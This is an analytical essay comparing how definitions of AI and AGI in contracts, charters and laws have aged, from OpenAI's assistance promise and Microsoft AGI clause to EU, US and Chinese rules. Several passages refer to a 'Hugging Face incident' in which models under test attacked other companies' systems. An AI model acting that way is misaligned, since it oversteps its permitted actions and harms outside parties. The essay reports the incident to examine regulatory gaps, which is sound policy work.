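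A year later, OpenAI also began to use AGI in its dealings with Microsoft, to mark when Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end. The two companies repeatedly changed how they would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and in April 2026 they stopped tying payments to AGI. OpenAI appears never to have published how it would decide when it had to help a competitor.

### What the promise leaves open

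Suppose a competitor announced that it expected to build AGI within eighteen months. Before OpenAI had to help, somebody would need to decide:

- whether the planned system would really be AGI
- how likely the competitor was to succeed, since the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition
- whether the competitor would get there before OpenAI
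- whether it was value-aligned and safety-conscious
- what OpenAI would have to stop doing, and what help it would owe

The charter does not specify who makes these decisions. It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so the competitor would have to accept the terms too. OpenAI's board would presumably act for the company. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes a former OpenAI web page stating that the board determined "when we've attained AGI", but that power covered only OpenAI's own systems.

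The definition of AGI is hard to apply because "most" could refer to jobs, hours or pay. If desk work made up 45% of working hours but 60% of wages, a system that did all of it better than people would be AGI by wages but not by hours. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as covering "cognitive tasks". The charter does not contain that limit, which would let a developer reach AGI without building robots. Work also tends to lose economic value once machines do it cheaply, so the tasks that a system has to master would change as AI improved.

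Even with a perfect definition of AGI, OpenAI would have to forecast a competitor's progress, probably without seeing its confidential research. OpenAI might put the competitor's chance of success at 40% when the competitor put it at 60%. It could also conclude that it was ahead of the competitor, and then the promise would not apply.

OpenAI could have stopped competing on its own, but helping another laboratory might also have required Microsoft's consent. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that Microsoft still had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products, so OpenAI may not have been free to hand over its models.

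### AGI as a contract term

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that excluding AGI was probably an easy concession when the technology seemed remote.

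As Microsoft invested more in OpenAI, more money depended on when OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI. According to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling published by FindLaw in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion for its 2019 investment, $12 billion for another in 2021 and $60 billion for a third in January 2023. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion, the sum of these limits, to its board in January 2023. But OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried it would declare this too early.

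The 2023 agreement reportedly reduced that danger with a financial test. Willison quotes The Information's report that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the systems also had to outperform humans. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

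Profit is easier to measure than superiority to humans, although the companies would still have had to judge how much a system was capable of earning. The test also suited its purpose of letting investors collect their returns before they lost their rights. It would have been a bad test for the charter, because a competitor's model might be extremely dangerous long before it could earn anyone $100 billion.

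Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The table follows the changes.

| Date | How the companies would establish AGI | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The announcement gave no procedure | Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI decides, but its systems must be able to generate about $100 billion in profits | AGI falls outside Microsoft's licences |
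| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and the panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue end. Its rights to research methods also end, in 2030 at the latest. Its rights to models and products continue through 2032 |
| April 2026 | The published terms no longer mention AGI | Nothing: OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

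The panel gave each company some protection against the other. Reuters put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20%, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. But the announcement had only one sentence about the panel, which TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* quotes in full. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts or what evidence the experts would need.

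The October terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies said only that these thresholds were much larger than the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

In their February 2026 statement, the companies wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it "remains the same". Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment under which its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI did not say so directly in the announcement, and it did not mention the rights to research methods that had depended on the panel. But its president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September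 that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

The panel had been part of the published terms for six months and appears never to have judged a claim. The companies ended up with fixed dates and a cap, so they can calculate what OpenAI owes without knowing what AGI is. GeekWire, citing The Information, put the cap at $38 billion.

### What company leaders meant by AGI

While the contract still depended on AGI, the heads of AI companies were losing interest in the term or changing what they meant by it. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of a company declaring for itself that it had reached an AGI milestone. According to Reuters, he preferred 10% growth in the world economy as a benchmark. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is commonly reported to have chosen "powerful AI" over "AGI" in an October 2024 essay.

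OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025 that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". That August, he called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* contrasts this remark with the agreement OpenAI announced in October, in which billions of dollars depended on the term. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were meanwhile aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and planned to "define what that means" when the time came.

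Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. A few months later he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", and that OpenAI therefore no longer made deals that would end when AGI arrived. Yet The Information reported that part of Amazon's new investment might depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

Altman then turned to the word "singularity", meaning a point at which AI advances beyond human control and understanding. In July 2026 he claimed it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that in December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders added that the term has no agreed measurable threshold.

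Brockman made the most explicit statement about AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him welcoming reporters to "the AGI era" and calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term.

The contract protected Microsoft from this kind of talk because only a declaration verified by the panel counted, so Microsoft lost nothing when Altman said that OpenAI had built AGI. The charter has no equivalent protection. If OpenAI's leaders come to believe, even without any formal decision, that they have already built AGI, no competitor can build it "before we do", and the promise to help one no longer applies.

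### Why only the contract got a procedure

Microsoft had a signed agreement, lawyers and a great deal of money at risk, so it could insist on a check before OpenAI ended its rights. Nobody was in a comparable position under the charter. The competitor that might benefit from the promise was unidentified, and the public, whose safety the promise was meant to protect, was not a party to any agreement. OpenAI would also have been the one judging whether a competitor met the conditions, and it had a strong interest in finding that none did, because otherwise it would have to stop competing.

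OpenAI still treated the assistance clause as important in 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause among the features of OpenAI's structure meant to give the company good incentives. The list also included the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI and its investors wrote the cap into contracts with specific sums, but the assistance clause remained as OpenAI had written it in 2018.

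Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it might be for an outsider to enforce such a clause. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a closed, for-profit business. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor could bring this kind of claim, but in May she accepted an advisory jury's verdict that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she dismissed his claims. The lawsuit was not about the promise to assist competitors. Even if Musk had sued in time, he would have had trouble relying on that promise, because he gave most of his roughly $38 million before OpenAI published the charter. A competing laboratory would not normally have donated, so it could not sue as a donor.

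The promise may no longer be OpenAI's policy. On 26 April 2026, the day before the Microsoft amendment, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles*, and the promise is not among them. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve slowing down, but the passage does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project.

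OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing the charter, which was still on its website in June. That month OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones. Altman had promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but the document containing that promise does not mention the assistance clause. A competitor that wanted to invoke the clause today could not be sure whether OpenAI still considered itself bound by it.

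### Whether the vagueness was avoidable

OpenAI could fairly reply that a charter states intentions, and that nobody in 2018 knew enough about AGI to write a precise rule. The history of the Microsoft contract supports this, since two large companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a profit test, then a panel, and finally gave up on the concept. The charter was more specific than the 2019 licensing announcement in one respect, because it suggested a probability and a two-year period. Leaving the form of assistance open also made sense, since a small laboratory might need computing power and a large one might need only safety research.

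But uncertainty about the technology doesn't explain why OpenAI never named anyone to apply the promise. In October 2025 it accepted that outside experts could judge whether its own systems were AGI, although no one had settled what AGI meant. It could have asked a similar panel to talk confidentially with competitors each year and report on whether any competitor met the charter's conditions. The experts might have disagreed or forecast badly, but OpenAI would have had to answer their report publicly.

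Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay for damage from rare disasters. After disputes over vague terms, including a five-year legal fight after a 2008 hurricane, issuers moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar change when they adopted fixed dates. A date would not work for the charter, because its promise was about a race whose timing nobody knew. OpenAI could have used a measurable sign that the race had reached its last stage, such as the share of a competitor's research done by AI, though Anthropic's experience with its own research threshold suggests that this would have needed frequent revision.

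Altman now wants governments to deal with the danger the charter described. In the December interview he said he was not very confident that fully automated self-improvement would go well for people, and that "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" it may go. Government limits could bind every developer, including those that never made a promise like OpenAI's. But he also proposed limiting how intelligent models may become relative to people, and a legislature would find that limit at least as hard to define as AGI.

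## Which kinds of definition lasted, and why

OpenAI and Microsoft took almost seven years to replace "AGI" with fixed dates in their contract, while Nvidia took about a month to offer a chip just outside the American export limits. The table compares all nine cases, with the two older American rules on separate lines.

| Case | Basis of the scope | What changed | Missed or swept in | Time to the first gap | Repair |
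|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocalls | A number generator, or an artificial or recorded voice | Callers dialed from stored lists, and AI voices arrived | Missed list dialers, but still covered AI voices | 30 years, to the Supreme Court's ruling | None for dialers; an FCC ruling for AI voices |
| Chip exports | Processing score and transfer rate together | Nvidia cut the transfer rate | Missed the A800 | About a month | New limits a year later |
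| AI systems in EU law | A list of techniques, later "infers" | Legislators and officials changed the wording | The list swept in ordinary statistics; the guidelines may exclude some credit scores | None needed: critics objected to the draft at once | New wording, then guidelines |
| General-purpose models | Intended purpose | Developers offered models with no single purpose | Missed the models' developers | Four months, while still a draft | A new chapter of the Act |
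| American frontier laws | 10^26 operations | Training became more efficient | Missed most of the Claude models released in 2026 | Less than a year | None yet; first official advice due in January 2027 |
| Hugging Face incident | In California, a frontier model and severe harm; in the EU, release | Models under test could attack other companies | Missed by California; disputed in the EU | Less than seven months in California | Recommendations, but no new statute |
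| Hiring tools in New York City | The weight of a tool's output | The city narrowed the wording | Missed employers that give a person more say | Before enforcement began | None in the city; Colorado chose a broader test |
| Voluntary commitments | Rank among the best models | Companies classified their own models | GPT-4.1 had no safety report | About 11 months after Seoul | None |
| Safety frameworks | Dangerous abilities | Tests became too easy, and companies changed their minds | Anthropic decided that its self-replication threshold was too strict | About a year | Repeated rewriting |
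| OpenAI's charter and contract | AGI | More money came to depend on the term | Nobody, as far as is known | About four years, to the reported profit test | Fixed dates in the contract; nothing in the charter |

These cases were chosen because they are instructive, so they can't show how often definitions fail. A definition that had worked for twenty years without trouble would not have been included. Estimating a failure rate would require following every AI rule adopted in a given year. The times are also only roughly comparable, because each is measured to the date when someone established the gap. Facebook, for example, was sending texts from a stored list long before the Supreme Court ruled that the robocall law didn't cover this.

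### Four kinds of definition compared

The cases are better evidence of how each kind of definition fails.

| Kind | Durability | Certainty for those bound | Cost of proof | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Varies from almost none to decades | High | Low for developers, higher for outsiders | Easy if another technique does the same job |
| Function | High | Low in borderline cases | High if it depends on how a customer uses the system | Hard by redesign, easier by adding a nominal human role |
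| Capability | High for the words, low for the tests | Low before training ends | Highest | Easy if the company judges itself |
| Compute | Low | High, even before training | Low for developers, high for outsiders | Easy for developers with efficient methods |

Technique-based definitions vary widely in how long they last because their drafters have to guess which techniques will stay in use. The export-control entry on "neural computers" never described the machines that people went on to use for AI. The EU's 2021 list, by contrast, named deep learning, which is still the basis of the leading models.

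Function-based definitions have needed the fewest changes for new technology. New York City's hiring law covers language models that score résumés, although the council passed it before ChatGPT came out. The law's weak point was its test of how much a tool must assist a decision, which city officials interpreted narrowly.

The wording of a capability-based definition can also last, but someone has to turn it into a test. In 2026, Anthropic could still describe the work of an entry-level researcher, but it no longer had a test that could rule out a model being able to do it. Compute thresholds don't have this problem, but they go out of date fastest.

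Exact limits give companies certainty but also make a rule easier to evade. Nvidia could design the A800 to stay within the export rule because the rule gave exact limits. If the rule had covered chips "suitable for training advanced AI", Nvidia would have had to guess what officials would accept and might have been more cautious. But companies making harmless chips would have had to guess too, and officials would have had to argue about every product.

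A definition should also last longer if it accepts any one of several conditions than if it requires all of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three conditions has an 80% chance of still fitting its intended target after five years, independently of the others. A definition that requires all three then has a 0.8³ ≈ 51% chance of still fitting, while one that accepts any of the three has a 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99% chance.

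Real conditions don't fail independently, but in these cases the definition that joined its conditions with "or" still outlasted the one that used "and". The robocall ban applies to an autodialer *or* an artificial voice, so it still covered AI voices after the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialer. The chip rule applied only to chips with a high score *and* a high transfer rate, so Nvidia had to change only one of them to avoid the rule. The drawback of "or" is that a definition can cover too much, as with the five alternative definitions of AI in section 238(g). That does little harm in a law that sets up an office, but much more in one that imposes fines.

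### Technology neutrality and its critics

Many lawyers would try to avoid these problems by applying the principle of technology neutrality. Ojanen gives emissions trading as a typical example, because it rewards companies for cutting carbon without telling them how. The EU wrote the principle into its telecommunications rules in 2002, and Ojanen thinks those rules have largely adapted to later changes in the industry.

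Supporters of technology neutrality, however, use the term in different senses, as Reed (2007) pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*. Reed also questioned whether neutrality achieves what legislators want. Ojanen draws on Reed to distinguish the aim of making a law last, which usually means letting it cover new technology, from the aim of leaving companies free to innovate, which usually means limiting what the law covers.

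In the debate over the AI Act, civil society groups stressed the first aim and industry the second. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, argued in 2023 that a neutral AI Act would address only the concerns raised by machine learning that people can't interpret. Ojanen fairly replies that singling out one kind of AI is the opposite of neutral.

Koops (2006) argues in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* that laws should be abstract enough about technology to last, but specific enough that people can tell what they require. The right balance depends on the law's goal, how quickly the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. Koops suggests mixing abstract and concrete rules at different levels and evaluating them periodically.

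The EU's rules on systemic risk follow this design, with a lasting general standard and a compute threshold that the Commission can change. The threshold is outdated but the Commission hasn't changed it, which shows that officials may not update details that go out of date quickly, even when they can do so easily.

A law can also become outdated without naming any technology. Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* that drafters still have a particular technology in mind, and that new technology exposes that assumption. The drafters of the EU's 2021 proposal seem to have pictured software sold for one purpose. The phrase "placed on the market" suggests a finished product, so it fits badly when a model does harm during testing. New York's hiring rule suggests a recruiter who weighs one score alongside their own judgment, so it is unclear how the rule applies to an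 employer that uses two AI scores and no recruiter.

Birnhack's idea is useful because drafters can look for the hidden picture before a law passes. It is much easier to find afterwards, but people sometimes see it in time. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others warned the Commission in August 2021 that its proposal had no way to deal with general-purpose AI. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the later rules, so he has an interest in defending them. But the dates support his main point, that people had identified the problem more than a year before ChatGPT.

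Brad Greenberg's criticism of neutrality comes from copyright. The American Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, groups Greenberg's objections under four headings:

- **Prediction:** Congress can't know what it will cost to apply an old law to a new technology.
- **Penumbra:** a broad law has a wide area of doubt, and Congress leaves it alone because it thinks a neutral law needs no updating.
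- **Perspective:** the result depends on what a judge looks at. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems' designs differed.
- **Pretense:** treating new technology like old technology can protect established businesses from new competitors.

The penumbra and perspective problems both appear in the AI cases. It is unclear which software "infers" under the EU's definition, and American judges have disagreed about whether a text message is a call.

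Greenberg would replace the open-ended wording with a list of technologies and anything substantively equivalent to them. Agency experts would decide what was equivalent. In most cases, the owner of a new technology outside the list would pay a fee set by the agency, and copyright owners could not shut the technology down. The European AI Forum similarly suggested extending the AI Act to software with equivalent effects.

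Linford agrees with much of the criticism but rejects the remedy, because courts would have to compare each new technology with several categories, which would create several areas of doubt instead of one. Copyright owners might also have to wait for the agency to tell them whether they had any rights. This objection is strongest when each category has different consequences. It would have mattered less for the EU's 2021 draft, which counted software as AI whichever listed technique it resembled.

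Ojanen reports that Paul Ohm, writing about surveillance law, saw an advantage in technology-specific laws because they go out of date and so make legislators return to the subject more regularly. This is a good argument for laws that grant a power. If police may tap telephones and criminals move to another technology, the police have to ask for a new power and justify it. When a law imposes a safety duty, the people it was meant to protect have to ask for the change, because the regulated company benefits while legislators do nothing. Congress, for example, has not changed the definition of an autodialer in the five years since the Supreme Court left that task to it.

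Ojanen also draws on Bennett Moses's view that neutrality should be a property of the whole legal system, not just of how laws are drafted. On this view, a narrow definition can be acceptable if someone will reliably replace it, while a broad one may still fail if the agency applying it narrows it, as happened in New York.

### Defining risks instead of AI

Schuett would avoid much of this dispute by not using "AI" to set a law's scope. He proposes six requirements for a legal definition, derived mainly from European and American legal principles. The definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable (easy to apply with the information people usually have) and flexible enough to allow for technical progress.

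In Schuett's assessment, existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the last requirement. They are too broad, too narrow and too vague, and it is debatable whether they are understandable or practicable. He therefore recommends that legislators start with the risk they want to reduce and define its main causes, which may be a technique, a use or a capability.

One objection is that courts deal with vague words all the time. Schuett answers that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is an extreme case. Leaving the definition to judges would not solve the problem either, because they would then have to find a good one.

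His own alternatives, definitions based on a technique, a use or a capability, don't meet every requirement either. He finds that each will always miss some risky systems, and that only definitions based on use avoid covering too much. He recommends combining them, but this makes a definition less durable if a system must meet every condition to be covered.

Later cases support his doubts about whether techniques would last, since some did and others didn't. He also expected new uses to emerge, as happened with the EU's draft. But he was too optimistic about capabilities, as Anthropic's repeated rewrites of its research threshold show.

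Schuett also wanted the EU to distinguish between techniques, because he thought a recruiting system based on simple statistics would pose different risks from one based on supervised learning. But linear regression fitted to past hiring decisions is both simple statistics and supervised learning, so the distinction would not separate simple systems from complex ones. A simple system can also reject people just as unfairly as a complex one.

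For AGI, Schuett suggested defining abilities that might lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement ("an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance"). A chess program that learns by playing against itself would fit this definition. A legislator could add that the system must improve its ability to do AI research, but that ability would then have to be measured, which Anthropic has found difficult.

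Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, goes further and would drop "AI" from legislation. He wants laws to focus on actions that may harm people in particular areas, such as medicine, policing and employment. This works well for hiring, because an unfair rejection does the same harm whatever software produced it.

But Waller also thinks that regulators generally need not consider experiments until they leave the laboratory. The Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test, is a counterexample. A law against breaking into computers would cover the harmful act, but only a rule that applied during development could require precautions beforehand.

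Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, take the opposite approach and try to find the right boundary around AI. They score definitions on seven criteria, including neutrality, objective wording, covering every AI technique and excluding everything that isn't AI. They check the boundary against examples from AI, other computing and other fields. They found none of the American, British, European and Brazilian proposals they examined good enough for regulation. The American bill, for instance, excluded only one kind of non-AI computer system, "passive computing infrastructure".

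This check is useful to drafters who have decided to regulate AI itself. It is less useful for judging whether a law is too broad in practice, because it covers only the definition and not the duties attached to it. In the EU draft, those duties applied mainly to high-risk uses.

### Whether exceptions made the EU's law more durable

In a 2025 study published in a Cambridge University Press journal, Ojanen argues that the rules for general-purpose models made the AI Act more durable. Ojanen bases this argument on an analysis of nine documents on the Act that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing, including the draft and final texts and statements from governments, industry and civil society. Ojanen examined how open the Act's definition is, how well the Act can deal with future risks and how durable its enforcement is.

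The evidence for this is limited because the documents show what people expected of the Act before most of its duties had begun to apply. Ojanen acknowledges that the Act's durability is so far only potential and depends on enforcement and politics.

Legislators mainly departed from the idea that the Act should regulate uses rather than the technology itself. The definition of a general-purpose model is based on what the model can do and names no technique. The compute threshold is more specific, but it also applies to any method of training. The study therefore supports adding rules for models to rules for uses, but gives little support to lists of techniques.

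Ojanen also doubts the common scholarly view that neutral laws cover too much and specific ones too little, and the cases fit this conclusion well. The EU's specific list of techniques covered too much, while the neutral term "intended purpose" left out the developers of general-purpose models.

Ojanen is more critical of the role of private European standards bodies, in which industry has a large role. These bodies turn the Act's general requirements for high-risk systems into technical standards. This keeps the law flexible, but it lets unelected organizations make choices about safety and rights. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) examines how flexible arrangements can also make the law less predictable for the companies that must follow it.

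### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Most of the disputes over frontier models concern whether a particular model is covered. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws apply instead to the companies that develop the most advanced AI, an approach they call entity-based regulation. A company might be covered if it spent more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development in a year. (This description of the proposal follows common accounts and is worth checking against the paper.)

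Many risks arguably come from how a company works as well as from the properties of one model. A company needs good security for all its research, and it can misuse a model without releasing it. Bank supervisors similarly examine the whole bank, not just its individual loans.

This would have avoided several of the gaps in the table. A company such as Anthropic would be covered whether it trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26. OpenAI could not have avoided a reporting duty by saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In the Hugging Face case, it would not have mattered how much computation the research model had used or whether OpenAI had released it. Officials would still have needed a definition of a reportable incident, and California's definition required severe harm.

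California's SB 53 already does part of this through its revenue threshold, but most of its duties still concern only models above the compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could miss a dangerous model built by a small company. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, far below any threshold meant for the largest companies, and the gap would widen as training became cheaper. The approach is more convincing if the most dangerous abilities appear first at the largest companies, which then have time to develop precautions that others can copy. It would still not stop a smaller company from reaching the same abilities a year later.

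A spending threshold can also cover too many companies. A large retailer might spend over $1 billion on software that predicts demand and recommends products, without training anything like a frontier model. Legislators could exclude the retailer by counting only spending on general-purpose models, but then they would again have to define those models.

Companies could try to avoid the threshold by dividing the work among subsidiaries or calling some of it ordinary engineering. Lawmakers can partly prevent the first tactic by counting a company and its affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. The second is harder to prevent, although an auditor can check a company's accounts more easily than an outsider can estimate its training compute. A spending test seems better as an addition to tests of the model than as a replacement for all of them. If a law covered any company that met either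 kind of test, a small developer of a dangerous model could not escape it just by being small.

### Ways of keeping a definition current

All of these definitions will eventually need changes. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends planned review and updating as the default for emerging technologies. The main methods of updating differ in how fast they are, who is accountable for the result, and how easily the regulated industry can influence it.

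| Method | Speed | Accountability | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Months in principle, years in practice | Parliament or the Council can block it | Medium: everyone lobbies the Commission |
| Agency rule | From immediate to about a year | Courts can review it, and elected officials oversee the agency | High where the industry follows the details and the public doesn't |
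| Yearly advice to a legislature | A year or more after each report | High: elected members vote | Medium: companies can lobby both the adviser and the legislature |
| Expiry date | Set in advance | High: elected members must vote again | High if companies gain when the law lapses |
| Court interpretation | Often years, and only if someone sues | Judges give reasons, and legislators can change the law | Low from lobbying, but large companies can settle cases they might lose |
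| China's narrow rules | Less than nine months for generative AI | Low: no elected legislature votes | High: officials and large companies negotiate over the details |

The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) describes delegated acts as slow and often politicised in practice. The unchanged compute threshold supports this. Ojanen writes that the Commission can update the definition of AI by delegated act, but only the 2021 draft allowed this, and only for its annex. Under the final Act, changing the definition requires new legislation.

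The EU passed an amendment in 2026, but Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only gave the EU more time. That criticism is mainly about burdens on high-risk systems, but it also applies to the definition, because the amendment postponed deadlines without settling the meaning of "infers".

A code of practice can be changed faster than a law. Uuk notes that nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the EU's code for general-purpose models, and sees the code as a way to update expectations without amending the law. But the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that help write a code can also make its requirements easier to meet.

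The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* reports a less favourable view of Europe. Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein found that the EU's rules are hard to adapt because they try to anticipate risks comprehensively. They compare these "guardrails" with American "leashes", which are more concrete rules that officials can use when needed. The university's summary describes a 2026 law as having "replaced" the AI Act, but the law only amended it.

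The chip rule is a good example of a leash because the Commerce Department fixed it within a year. The FCC's ruling on AI voices was even faster, taking effect the day it was released. But other American rules are poor examples. Congress hasn't updated the robocall law's definition of an autodialer, and California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53. How quickly a rule gets fixed depends more on whether an official has the power and a reason to act than on whether the rule is American or European.

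An agency that can revise a definition can also make it worse. The department that enforces New York City's hiring law narrowed it after industry lobbying. Few job applicants would have paid attention to a rule about how much weight an employer gives a software-generated score. The Commerce Department had a stronger reason to tighten its export rule, because the government saw exports to China as a matter of national security.

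Legislators may also simply never revisit a law, and Ojanen suggests that expiry dates could force them to review it regularly. A compute threshold would still go out of date unless the law expired very quickly. At the sixfold yearly fall in required compute that Ho and colleagues estimate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when a two-year law passed would take about 2.8 × 10^24 when it expired. Expiry also lets a law's opponents benefit from delay, because they can end the law by preventing a renewal vote instead of having to win a vote to repeal it.

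A legislature could also use a formula that lowers the threshold automatically, but the two efficiency estimates discussed earlier differ so much that choosing the wrong one could make the threshold about 45 times too low or too high after three years. The formula would need regular correction from new measurements, so someone would still have to decide which measurements to trust.

Courts can update a law without changing its words if they read it according to its purpose. Leenes describes a Dutch Supreme Court ruling that electricity could count as property under a provision protecting an owner's assets. The court reasoned that people can control, transfer and accumulate electricity, and that it has value. In the robocall case, by contrast, the US Supreme Court relied mainly on grammar and declined to broaden the definition to protect privacy.

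The Dutch approach would make many old definitions last longer, but it gives companies less warning. A company may not learn that its conduct was unlawful until a court rules against it. Judges can also disagree about a law's purpose, as the parties did over the robocall law.

### China's rule for each technique

China has written narrow rules for specific technologies and added new ones as products changed. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, cover services that rank, filter or recommend content, as well as systems that assign work, such as deliveries. Rules on "deep synthesis", which means using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video, followed in January 2023. (These dates and details are the commonly reported ones and are worth checking against the official texts.)

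Chinese officials issued the deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT came out. The rules already covered generated text, so they could apply to chatbots from the start. Officials still published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final measures took effect that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after that release.

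China could move this quickly partly because the Cyberspace Administration and other government bodies issued the measures without a vote in an elected legislature. They invited public comments, and the final text was milder than the draft. The draft made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final measures required them to take steps to improve it. The change may have been a sensible correction, since nobody can check every sentence in a huge collection of text. It also removed a duty that companies wanted to avoid, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

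Writing a new rule for each technique reduces the need to predict the future, because no single definition has to cover everything. But the rules can overlap. A Chinese app that recommends videos, alters users' photographs and answers questions with a chatbot may have to follow three sets of rules, and its lawyers have to work out which duties apply to which feature. The approach also works only for products that regulators have noticed. The generative AI measures cover services offered to the public but not research or internal use, so a model that broke into another company's systems during a private test would probably fall outside them.
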